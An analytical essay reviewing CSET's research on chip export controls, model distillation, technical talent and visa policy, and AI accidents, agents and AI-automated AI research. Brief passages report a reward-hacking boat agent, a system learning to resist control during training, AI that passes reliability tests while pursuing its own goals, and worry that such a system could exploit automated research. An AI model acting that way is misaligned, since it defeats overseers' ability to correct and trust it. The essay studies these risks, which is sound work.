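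The disagreement about the military is sharper. McFaul and Bresnick argued in 2026 that the PLA's requests for Nvidia chips were a reason to limit China's access to them. Dohmen and colleagues have the better case about small military projects, such as one that needed sixteen H100s. But the controls may still affect the PLA indirectly, because the companies whose models it wants to use, such as DeepSeek, need far more chips.

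### The case for selling chips to China

Nvidia, which has also donated to CSET, says the Chinese military is unlikely to depend on American technology. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Nvidia had described this risk accurately when it applied for export licenses, and Huang defended the company's position.

Other opponents accept the aim of the controls but doubt the results. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues that controls are worthwhile only if they slow China significantly and give the United States time to strengthen its lead, and that current policy does neither. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes an all-out Chinese effort to end dependence on foreign chips. It supports keeping the most advanced technology from China but says restrictions can't substitute for innovation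 at home.

These critics are right that the controls have strengthened China's determination, but selling more chips might not weaken it. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that China is pursuing every layer of AI, from chips to applications. The Chinese government has reasons to want its own chips whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell. And since Huawei can't meet domestic demand, Chinese companies would probably use Nvidia's chips in addition to Huawei's, so for the next few years larger sales would mostly increase China's total compute.

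In a similar reply to critics of the equipment controls, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that advanced foreign tools would have greatly improved China's ability to make high-bandwidth memory, which is now Huawei's main bottleneck. The controls do give Chinese toolmakers more customers, but so far losing foreign machines has hurt China more than the extra business has helped it.

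The sellers' case is stronger in the long run, and for running models rather than training them. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more when a model is generating its answer. If Huawei can solve its supply problem, it could become a serious competitor in other countries, and Nvidia would have lost years of sales in China.

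### From chips to models

A company short of chips can save effort by distilling a rival's model, which means using the outputs of a more advanced model (the "teacher") to improve a less advanced one (the "student"). For example, the company might send the teacher thousands of programming problems and train the student on the solutions. American companies worry that distillation gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of American compute.

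In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) pointed out that distillation is often legitimate. Google, for instance, distills its own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and academics use distillation in research. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported that Chinese companies were distilling their models in breach of their terms of service. Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions.

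Toner considered this strong evidence that distillation was happening but said public information didn't show how much it helped. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow American ones so quickly, because their researchers are innovative and have other ways of obtaining secrets. Distillation also can't copy a whole model. To do that, a thief needs the file of weights, which Toner called the companies' crown jewels.

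Her caution is reasonable, because the volume of data alone doesn't show that distillation is either trivial or decisive. If each of Anthropic's 16 million interactions produced 2,000 words, the total would be 32 billion words, perhaps 1% of the several trillion used to train a leading model. But developers use examples from a strong model late in training to teach particular skills such as programming, and at that stage a small amount of good data can have a large effect.

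Others treat distillation as a more serious threat. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as part of a Chinese campaign to overcome a large and growing compute shortage, alongside smuggling and remote access. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation the day after Toner testified, and Congress was considering a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) calls on the government to go further and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

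Toner warned against measures aimed only at distillation. A company that blocks suspicious users will also block some honest customers, and staff who look for distillation aren't looking for people using AI in cyberattacks. She preferred steps that would help against several threats at once:

- The Justice Department should make clear that AI companies can share information about attacks without breaking antitrust law.
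- Companies should improve their cybersecurity, and the law should let them vet and monitor employees who have access to important secrets. She wanted this done with care, because foreign researchers contribute so much to American AI.
- The FBI and intelligence agencies should find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation and whether their government helps.

She also argued that companies shouldn't use the fear of theft as an excuse for secrecy. Information about the results of safety tests, the goals developers train models to pursue, and how much AI is automating AI research would be valuable to the government, and most of it would be of little use to a competitor. This part of her testimony is closer to Danzig's concern about losing control of technology than to the usual argument about keeping ahead of China.

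The diffusion rule included an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS formally removed that control in November 2026, when it extended its chip controls to remote access, although Toner considered weights the most important asset to protect.

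## Technical talent and immigration as questions of security

CSET counts researchers as a strategic resource alongside chips and data, and since its first year it has studied how the United States gains and loses them. A government can require a license to export a chip, a machine or a file of model weights, but researchers mostly decide for themselves where to live, and they take their knowledge with them when they move.

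### Why people count as a strategic resource

In 2020, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed limiting foreign students and scholars to fixed stays of no more than four years. Under the existing rules, students could stay as long as their studies lasted. CSET's *Comment on Proposed Rule on Length of Stay for Nonimmigrant Students* (2020) called foreign students and scholars "critical national security assets". It objected that DHS had counted lost tuition as a cost of the rule but not lost researchers, some of whom would go to work for China.

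The comment assumes that American security depends on leading in technology, that leading in AI depends on skilled people, and that many of those people are foreign. Good evidence supports the last point. International students made up two-thirds of graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering at US universities, and two-thirds of the country's 50 most promising AI startups had an immigrant founder. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that researchers originally from China have contributed at least as much to top American AI papers as researchers from the United States. CSET's later survey, in which AI researchers worried more about talent than about compute, supports the second. Danzig's objection applies to the first, since more researchers don't by themselves make AI systems safer.

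### How to calculate a stay rate

A stay rate is the share of foreign graduates still living in the host country a given number of years after their degree. Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2022), in *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates*, chose a single date instead. They looked at where people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) from US universities were living in February 2017. Two of their graduating classes show how much the choice of cohort matters:

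| Class | Stayed | Left | Stay rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 5,076 | 2,752 | 65% |
| 2014 | 12,143 | 2,024 | 86% |
| Both together | 17,219 | 4,776 | 78% |

The combined rate is closer to that of the 2014 class because that class was nearly twice as large. Its members also had less than four years to leave, and STEM graduates can work in the United States for up to three years on a student visa. Time since graduation doesn't fully explain the difference between classes, because the class of 2000 had been out longer than the class of 2003, yet 79% of it was still in the country. Corrigan and colleagues found that more graduates left after the dot-com crash and the 2008 recession.

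The share of international AI PhDs who "stay" in the United States also depends on how long after graduation it is measured. According to CSET's *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), about 90% took an American job after graduating, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years.

### Who stays

The 2019 study used career data on 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of US universities, along with 43,000 immigration records and several surveys. Stay rates were above 90% for students from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, and about 75% for Europeans. Fewer than a fifth of those who left went to China. If fewer than a fifth leave within five years, China receives under 4% of the foreign AI PhDs that American universities train.

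The 2022 study covered all of STEM, using a National Science Foundation (NSF) survey sent to 124,580 people with doctorates. Of the roughly 178,000 foreigners who earned STEM PhDs between 2000 and 2015, 77% still lived in the United States in February 2017. The rate was 90% for Chinese graduates, 87% for Indians and 66% for those from other countries. The Chinese rate ranged from 96% for people who graduated in 2000 or 2001 to 85% for those from 2010 or 2011, and was 94% for those from 2014 or 2015.

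Corrigan and colleagues did not use the newer 2019 survey because NSF warned that graduates living abroad had responded less often, which can inflate a stay rate. This was a careful choice, but it means the figures predate most of the recent hostility between the two countries.

These studies also leave out most graduates. By CSET's count, American universities produced about 44,000 international master's graduates a year in AI-related fields and only 3,000 PhDs. O'Brien (2024) found that about three-quarters of foreign PhD graduates stay long-term, but only half of those with master's degrees and under a fifth of those with bachelor's degrees. In *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness*, Remco Zwetsloot, who led much of CSET's work on talent, proposed extending NSF's annual surveys to master's students.

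In its case for immigration reform, CSET warned that foreign PhD graduates would soon leave the United States. This was a forecast, since the 2019 study reported that stay rates had not fallen even though immigration obstacles had grown for two decades. CSET had two reasons for it. Other countries were competing harder for the same people, and the worst delays were too recent to have had their full effect. No country's citizens can receive more than 7% of the green cards issued in a year, and one projection put the wait for new Indian applicants at over 80 years. In a CSET survey that the 2020 comment cites, 46% of foreign AI PhDs still in the United States said immigration difficulties made them more likely to leave, though such answers are weaker evidence than actual departures.

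### Forecasting the supply of PhDs

In *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues (2021) forecast that China would produce nearly twice as many STEM PhDs as the United States in 2025, and more than three times as many if the U.S. count included only American students.

For every 100 people who started a STEM PhD in China, about 93 finished one six years later. Since 83,134 people started in 2019, about 77,000 should have graduated in 2025. The United States doesn't publish comparable figures for new students, so "China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth" assumes that the number of U.S. graduates would keep growing by 2.85% a year.

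The size of China's lead depends on which fields count:

| Fields | US, 2019 | China, 2019 | US, 2025 (forecast) | China, 2025 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, with health sciences | 33,759 | 49,498 | 39,959 | 77,179 |
| STEM, without health sciences | 30,609 | 39,830 | 35,622 | 59,053 |
| Science and engineering, with social sciences | 43,398 | 41,890 | 49,538 | 61,326 |

On the broadest definition, the United States was still ahead in 2019, and China's forecast lead for 2025 is only 24%. The quality of the degrees is also hard to compare. About 45% of China's PhDs came from its most elite universities, but some studies suggest that most Chinese PhDs end up in jobs with little or no research. (Fewer than half of American PhDs do research either.)

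Later figures support the direction of the forecast. Voronoi's *China is Now Churning Out More PhD STEM Grads Than the U.S* reports that China awarded over 50,000 STEM doctorates in 2022, compared with CSET's projection of 55,396. ITIF's *America’s Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) found that Chinese PhD numbers were still growing faster than American ones. Neither source confirms the projected near-doubling, because most of the forecast growth comes after 2022, when the much larger classes admitted from 2016 onward were due to finish.

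Stay rates have a limited effect on the comparison with China. CSET's forecast for 2025 includes about 16,700 foreign PhD graduates of American universities. If 77% of them stay and all the Americans do, the United States keeps about 36,100 new PhDs. If only half of the foreign graduates stay, it keeps about 31,600. China produces far more in either case, so retention mainly helps to limit the gap and keep particularly talented people.

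### The workforce at home

CSET also studies American workers. By 2024 it had built a dataset on the cybersecurity workforce from more than 513 million LinkedIn profiles. In 2025 it launched PATHWISE, an online tool that maps where employers want AI and cybersecurity workers and which institutions train them. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, PATHWISE combines federal education data with job postings and worker profiles from the company Lightcast. The tool can miss jobs and workers that don't appear online.

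One of the new workforce studies limits the "AI workforce" to people who develop AI, while earlier counts often included people who only use AI tools. CSET's *识别人工智能开发人员*, a Chinese repost of the study's summary, puts these development jobs at under 1% of US employment. In such a small workforce, a few thousand foreign PhDs a year matter more than they would in the economy as a whole. CSET staff wrote in 2025 that the evidence of a shortage was strongest for computer research scientists, whose numbers grew by 73% between 2015 and 2019 while their average pay rose by 27%.

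### Proclamation 10043

National-security concerns are a reason both to admit foreign researchers and to restrict them. A talented student who receives a visa to work in an American laboratory also gains access to its knowledge, and CSET's work on technology transfer lists students among China's channels. A high stay rate addresses only the fear that people will take knowledge home, because those who stay can still share it. In Axios' *International STEM graduates stick around the US* (2022), Jack Corrigan acknowledged that research security remained a concern even though few PhD graduates leave.

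The White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) was meant to separate risky students from the rest. It denies student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers who have had ties to an organization that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. Undergraduates are exempt, and so are people in fields that wouldn't contribute to military-civil fusion. The proclamation doesn't list these organizations or fields.

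*Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) estimates that the restrictions would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. The estimate assumes that officials would mainly target 11 civilian universities on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations it names. Seven of these are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which have long-standing ties to China's arms industry. The universities' employment reports suggest that 2,847 of their 2019 graduates went straight to the United States for further study. The estimate is higher because it also includes people who worked or studied elsewhere first and people with other suspect ties.

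The team rightly had low confidence in this estimate. Four of the 11 universities didn't report how many graduates chose the United States, so the team assumed that 32% of those going abroad did, the average for the other seven. These four account for 1,353 of the 2,847. The team had no data on the additional students, and its final range is the one unnamed officials had already given reporters.

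US officials emphasized that the estimated 3,000 to 5,000 students were only about 1% of the 370,000 Chinese students in the country. But the estimate is for one year's arrivals, so Zwetsloot and colleagues compared it with the 18,732 Chinese students who start STEM graduate programs each year and got 16% to 27%. That comparison is fairer, though the percentages are probably somewhat high because the employment reports cover graduates in every field.

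The study took no position on whether the proclamation was a good idea, but CSET's stay rates allow a rough test. About 820 students from the targeted universities were starting American PhDs each year. If 90% of them would have stayed, as Chinese PhDs in general did, then barring them all would keep out about 740 future residents each year to exclude about 80 people who would have left. The true ratio may be lower, since graduates of universities with defense ties may go home more often. It is also lower for master's students, who make up about three-quarters of those affected and are more likely to leave.

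The rule can exclude people the United States has spent years training. The PIE News describes a fifth-year PhD student, working on AI in transportation, who visited her family in China and couldn't get a visa to return. President Biden kept the proclamation. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021), updated in August 2024, reported that a few of the university's graduate students had been unable to get visas.

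### Scientists who return to China

In the CSET report *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) argue that China may benefit more from some scientists while they work abroad than after they return. If so, keeping those scientists in the country may not be a gain for the United States.

Hannas and colleagues' main example is Gao Huajian, an expert in mechanics and materials who spent about 40 years abroad, mostly at American universities, before joining Tsinghua University in January 2024. While abroad, he held positions at Chinese institutes, sat on the editorial boards of four Chinese journals and wrote many papers with colleagues in China. More than 20 of the researchers he trained returned to China and became leading figures there. Hannas and colleagues suggest that China had already received much of what Gao had to offer by the time he moved.

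They also cite two studies of a Chinese program that recruits young scientists from overseas. One found that scientists who accepted the program's offers typically ranked in the top 15% of their peers by publications, while those who declined ranked in the top 10%. The other found that recruits published about 30% less after they returned.

Gao's case shows that a scientist can help China from abroad, but not how common this is, and Hannas and colleagues call for broader research. Whether the claim about productivity holds depends on the field. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* found that chemists who returned later outperformed similar colleagues who stayed in the United States, while returning life scientists fell behind theirs and returning physicists had mixed results. It would be risky to assume that AI researchers follow either pattern.

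The Quincy Institute similarly argues that the United States benefits even from students who eventually go home, because they spend years producing papers, patents and products there. Both arguments suggest judging what researchers do and share, since where they finally live is a poor guide to who benefits. Hannas and colleagues still want to keep Chinese scientists in the United States through better pay, faster citizenship for the most talented and an end to prosecutions for marginal offenses. They also want clear rules on what scientists may share and closer monitoring of one-sided exchanges.

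### From recommendations to visa policy

In 2019 CSET recommended protecting foreign graduates' right to work after their studies, creating a visa for entrepreneurs and shortening the path to a green card. The Biden administration moved in this direction where it could act without Congress. In January 2022 the Department of Homeland Security (2022) updated its list of STEM fields, whose foreign graduates can work on a student visa for three years, rather than the usual one, under Optional Practical Training. The House of Representatives voted that February to exempt STEM PhDs from the country limits on green cards, but the exemption didn't become law. These steps fit CSET's advice, although many universities, companies and immigration groups wanted the same things.

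CSET makes a more specific claim about the STEM list in its 2024 annual report, which says that its analysis of degree designations, done with immigration policy organizations, "helped shape" DHS policies. The analysis did reach DHS. According to the American Immigration Council's *Strengthening America’s Workforce of Immigrant STEM Workers*, six organizations used CSET's findings to nominate eight fields that supply technical AI workers, including general economics, geography and clinical psychology. Their letter, which Immigration Impact (2024) published, draws on the PATHWISE project's definition of the AI workforce. But when the Department of Homeland Security (2024) updated the list that July, it added only one field. At least seven of the eight nominations had therefore not succeeded, and CSET's claim of influence needs better evidence.

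CSET's 2025 annual report mentions a formal response to the Trump administration's request for information on high-skilled immigration. This is probably Oschinski et al. (2025), in *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce*, which two CSET researchers wrote with an analyst from IFP and an immigration lawyer, although the request itself concerned the administration's AI Action Plan. The response begins by saying that "U.S. AI dominance" requires international talent. Its proposals include:

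- adding AI jobs to Schedule A, a list of shortage occupations with faster green-card processing, which the government hasn't updated since the 1990s
- letting AI researchers renew work visas without leaving the country
- using more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorized but the government never issued
- starting a "Project Paperclip 2.0", named after the program that recruited German rocket scientists, to hire leading researchers away from places such as Chinese AI laboratories.

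The last proposal goes furthest in treating people as a strategic resource, since it aims to weaken a rival as well as strengthen the United States. It also conflicts with Proclamation 10043, because some of the people most worth recruiting may have studied at the universities the proclamation targets.

The administration's main actions in 2025 went the other way:

- It announced plans to revoke the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". The Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work* put the number at risk at over 150,000, out of 283,025 Chinese and Hong Kong students then in the country.
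- On August 28, DHS again proposed fixed stays for foreign students, the idea CSET had opposed in 2020.
- On September 19, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the usual work visa for skilled foreigners. According to NFAP's *Analysis of Claims in Presidential Proclamation on H-1B Visas* (2025), the order was to last for 12 months from September 21, 2025, and the president could renew it.
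- The government also proposed giving better-paid applicants up to four entries in the H-1B lottery and the lowest-paid only one, as the MIT International Students Office's *USCIS Proposed Rule for Weighted Selection Process in H-1B Cap Lottery* explains. That could help senior AI researchers, but would hurt many recent graduates.

Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) estimated that if the number of foreign STEM graduates fell by one-third, the United States would have over 11% fewer highly skilled STEM workers with PhDs. They also estimated that after a decade it would lose economic output equivalent to $240 billion to $481 billion a year today. The workforce figure is more reliable, because the output figure also depends on how much each lost worker would have contributed to innovation.

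### Where AI researchers go now

A growing share of the world's top AI researchers come from China. Myers (2026) cites a 2025 study of 4,622 people who had published at leading AI conferences, which found that 38% were Chinese, up from 29% in 2020. The same paper reports that the United States still kept nearly 80% of the talent it attracted.

Reports of scientists moving to China sound more alarming. ICAS's *Coming Home* counts at least 85 scientists and engineers who left jobs in the United States for Chinese research institutions between early 2024 and late 2025, more than half of them in 2025. Lo's *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions* reports an earlier count of at least 1,400 scientists who switched from American to Chinese institutions in a single year. The two counts aren't comparable, because changes of affiliation are much more common than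 prominent departures. Both cover science in general, not AI specifically.

Neither count measures how many people could have left. About 50,000 Chinese citizens who earned American STEM PhDs between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in 2017, and 1,400 is under 3% of that group alone. A loss of that size is modest in one year, but it would be serious if it continued for a decade and fewer new students arrived. Stay rates won't show such a change soon, because the five-year rate for people who graduated in 2025, when the visa rules began to tighten, won't be available until 2030 at the earliest.

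## AI accidents and reliability as security problems

CSET's work on chips and immigration is mainly about keeping ahead of China. Its research on accidents addresses Danzig's warning in *Technology Roulette* that a country can lose control of its own technology.

### What counts as an AI accident

An AI accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way its designers or users did not intend. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and what the user wants is harmful. In an attack, an outsider deliberately makes the system fail. An ordinary software failure is also unintended, but it comes from instructions a programmer wrote, so a programmer can usually find and correct the mistake. A machine-learning system gets its behavior from data, so there may be no faulty line of code to find.

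In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) imagine an American missile-defense system that mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike. Although the failure involves a weapon and could start a war, it is an accident because nobody wanted the system to fire at a glare.

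In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that the ship's Aegis air-defense system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. The shootdown doesn't meet the definition of an AI accident because Aegis behaved as intended. The definition therefore leaves out harm caused when people misread a system that is working properly.

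Arnold and Toner also describe an attack in which insurgents steal the code of an Air Force targeting program and work out patterns that it will reliably label as enemy or non-enemy. The insurgents paint the "enemy" patterns on school buses and the others on their own vehicles, and Air Force analysts order strikes on the buses. Arnold and Toner count this as an accident as well as an attack, because the software did something that nobody in the Air Force intended.

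Distinguishing accidents from attacks is still useful because they call for different tests. A program that misreads one image in a million may be reliable enough for many purposes, but an attacker who finds such an image can show it to the program every time. Research funders have made the same distinction. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate* (2024) notes that a National Science Foundation program on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, funded that work separately.

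### Robustness, interpretability and specification

Engineers can show that an aircraft's control system is extremely unlikely to fail, but CSET notes that nobody could yet give such a guarantee for modern machine learning. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of short papers for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) sorted the reasons into problems of robustness, assurance and specification, using a scheme from DeepMind's safety researchers. One of the papers covers interpretability, which helps provide assurance, meaning people's ability to understand and control a system in use.

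A robust system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions. Another of Arnold and Toner's hypothetical examples is a phone app that checks photographs for skin cancer, which its developers trained and tested mainly on northern Europeans. If the app is right 96% of the time on light skin and 60% of the time on dark skin, and 98 of every 100 test photographs show light skin, its overall score is 0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 95%. In a country with many Black users, it would make far more mistakes than that score suggests. Developers can't solve this just by imagining unusual cases, because, as CSET warns, people can't always tell which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model. For example, researchers have made vision systems miss stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs.

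To explain interpretability, Rudner and Toner start with a simple model that predicts salaries by multiplying a person's age by one number and years of schooling by another. Anyone can see how much an extra year of either adds to the prediction. A deep neural network has millions or billions of such numbers, and they don't each correspond to one fact about the input. Researchers can look up every number and still not know why the network mistook a cat for a dog.

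One partial remedy is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. In Rudner and Toner's example, the map for a dog highlights the dog, but the map for a sailboat also highlights the ocean. This gives a user reason to suspect that the network would do worse with a sailboat on a trailer. The map can't confirm this, because it shows what influenced one answer and not what would have changed it. Rudner and Toner also suggested using simpler models whenever possible, but an army that adopts a large language model gives up that option.

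Specification is the task of telling a system what its designers want. Rudner and Toner distinguish the designers' intended goal (the ideal specification) from the objective they give the system (the design specification) and from what the system does (the revealed specification). OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a boat-racing game in which all three differed. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but they trained it to score as many points as possible, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The boat learned to loop endlessly in a harbor, repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race.

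Anyone watching could see that failure, but Rudner and Toner are more concerned about failures that appear slowly, such as Amazon's experimental tool for rating résumés. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates but trained the tool on people it had already hired, and the tool learned to mark down résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner advise officials to ask what objective a system has and what perverse behavior that objective could encourage.

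### Why Arnold and Toner expected more accidents

Arnold and Toner argue that machine learning is powerful but fragile, and that organizations will put it into power plants, hospitals and weapons anyway because the benefits are large, the risks are uncertain, and competitors may not wait. A fragile model may then stay in use for decades, just as programs written in COBOL, a language from 1960, have. Its users will come to trust it and stop checking it. Better technology and pressure from customers will help, but Arnold and Toner don't expect them to be enough without government action.

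They expect severe accidents to be more likely when developers rush, when a system's parts affect one another in hidden ways, when machines act too fast for people to intervene, and when operators are untrained or distracted. Using copies of the same model adds to the danger, because one flaw could make any self-driving car in a fleet crash. In the magazine article *How AI Could Go*, Toner called the military a particularly high-risk area, partly because weapons are involved.

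Arnold and Toner give good reasons to expect more accidents but do not estimate how many. They based most of their fictional scenarios on real incidents, but the AI accidents they could document, such as wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches, were much smaller than the disasters they imagined. Their point about old models also applies better to weapons and industrial equipment than to chatbots, which companies replace every few months.

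They made four recommendations:

- The government should collect reports of accidents and near misses, as it does in aviation. It could promise companies confidentiality or require them to report.
- It should pay for AI safety research, which at the time received almost none of the billions spent on AI research.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should develop standards and a national testbed for AI systems.
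- The United States should work with other countries to prevent accidents, possibly including China, which faces the same risks.

The government has acted on parts of this. NIST published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023, though Congress had ordered it before Arnold and Toner wrote, and the National Science Foundation's program funded safety research. Accident reporting has moved more slowly. In January 2025, Dixon and Frase were still working out for CSET what a mandatory report should contain (*AI Incidents*, 2025). They want a federal system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

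### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. People may fail to act because no alarm sounded, or follow the system's bad advice. Kahn and colleagues looked for its causes in users, technical design and organizations.

Tesla's Autopilot illustrates the problem with users. Shortly before the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot, in 2016, the company's president wrote that he had driven past exits because he was immersed in emails or calls. The driver who died had been watching a movie and had ignored several alerts. Federal investigators later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, but the remedy was a software update that added alerts and controls, without any training for drivers.

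Poor design can mislead even highly trained pilots. Airbus sets limits that pilots can't exceed, while Boeing lets pilots override its limits. Both approaches have good safety records, but both have failed. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX without explaining it properly to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France Airbus shut off after ice caused inconsistent speed readings. The crew stalled the plane and, amid many warnings, failed to recognize what was happening. Some experts also thought automation had left pilots short of practice.

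The Army and Navy used similar air-defense systems in opposite ways. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the Army trained crews through rote drills. In some of Patriot's three friendly-fire incidents in 2003, the system required a person to confirm the shot, and that person wrongly did so. The Navy taught Aegis crews to be skeptical of the equipment, but the crew of the USS Vincennes still misread a correct identification.

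Kahn and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop can't prevent every accident, and their cases amply support this. But they chose cases that had ended badly, so they can't show how often automation bias causes harm or whether the Army's approach is safer than the Navy's. Experiments are better suited to measuring the bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin have since tested West Point cadets for both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion. They noted that the United States was already using AI to support decisions in its war against Iran.

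*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame for military accidents on how the armed forces buy and develop software. After the USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for certifying military AI before the government awards a contract. It argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that little can be done about oversight once a system is in the field. This is compatible with CSET's account, which also covers bad design. Certification would be most useful if the tests included tired and hurried crews.

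### What the security frame does to safety

The best argument for treating AI safety as a security matter is that armies need weapons they can predict. A commander can't plan around a system that fails unexpectedly, and such a system may kill the commander's own troops. Reliability is part of military strength, so even an official who cares only about beating China has a reason to pay for testing. The National Security Commission on AI, on which Matheny sat, made this argument in 2021. FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* quotes the commission's warning that if AI systems routinely fail, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them and Congress won't fund them. This argument can persuade officials with large budgets who might ignore an appeal to ethics. Rivals can also cooperate on reliability, since Americans would be safer if China's early-warning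 software were reliable too.

Competition can weaken the incentive to test a weapon, because an official who fears that China will field one first also has a reason to skip the tests.

The national-security frame can also leave out harm to civilians. Suppose a targeting system detects 95% of enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. In an area with 50 enemy vehicles and 5,000 civilian ones, it will flag about 48 enemy vehicles and 50 civilian ones. If each strike uses a scarce missile, the commander has a strong military reason to demand a better system. If missiles are plentiful, that reason is much weaker, but the civilians are in just as much danger. The laws of war still apply, but they protect civilians for reasons other than military advantage. Arnold and Toner included civilians, such as schoolchildren and patients, among the victims of AI accidents, so CSET's idea of an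 accident may be broader than a commander's.

Loss of human control over AI fits the idea of reliability even less well. Most of CSET's accidents involve a system doing its job badly, whereas people who fear loss of control worry about a system that does its job very well while pursuing its own goals. Such a system could pass every reliability test, and each success would encourage people to give it more authority. Making AI more dependable could then bring loss of control closer. Arnold and Toner gave this possibility one sentence, noting that a system might learn to resist control during training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, makes it a priority. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR says it aims to assess the near-term risk of losing control across the whole industry.

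The national-security frame leaves room for the risk of losing control of an AI system, since a state that lost control of its AI would lose power too. But a military's testing budget is likely to go mostly to problems it knows how to test for, such as whether a system recognizes a submarine. It knows much less about how to test whether a system would behave the same way once nobody could stop it.

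### From accidents to agents

CSET gradually moved toward studying more advanced systems. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used CSET's research clusters to track work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from people rather than being given a fixed formula. Toner also ran CSET's Foundational Research Grants program, which pays outside scientists for technical work on AI's long-term implications for national security. Its calls for proposals have covered how to assure general-purpose systems, how to release the most advanced models, and the risks of models that companies use internally.

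In May 2024 CSET held a workshop on AI agents, systems that pursue complicated goals with little supervision, and published a report that October. The report treated agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if it has more complex goals and surroundings, plans more independently and acts more directly on the world. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent with access to a bank account may spend money before anyone can intervene. Participants discussed how to measure agents' abilities, what technical guardrails they need, and who is legally responsible for the harm they do.

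Agents also make the definition of an accident harder to apply. A user who gives an agent a broad goal leaves most of the steps open, so it may be unclear which steps the user intended.

### AI that does AI research

In July 2025 CSET brought together people from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits to discuss AI that helps develop better AI. Toner, Beers and colleagues published the findings in *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026.

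The participants agreed that leading companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them. One company employee described using internal tools to generate about 1,000 training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. Participants also broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, was possible and that preparations should begin now. Automation could be dangerous even without an explosion, because people would oversee less of the research and have less time to respond to each new ability. Some participants worried that a system with unwanted goals might use the research process to pursue them.

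They disagreed about how far automation would go. Toner and colleagues traced much of the argument to four different pictures of how it works:

| Model | What AI does to research | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Automates a growing share, and the gains compound | Research becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive |
| Fizzle | Automates a growing share, but the gains are too small to compound | Capabilities level off fairly early |
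| Amdahl's law | Automates only some kinds of work | The remaining work sets the pace, and people stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Automates existing work, but progress keeps requiring new work that only people can do | Progress may be very fast, but people stay central |

Amdahl's law, from computer science, can be applied to research. If AI makes 80% of research work 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, research takes 0.20 + 0.80/100, or 0.208, of the original time, which makes it only 4.8 times as fast. If AI also learns to do half of the remaining work at the same speed, research becomes 9.2 times as fast. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on whether the last part of the work resists automation.

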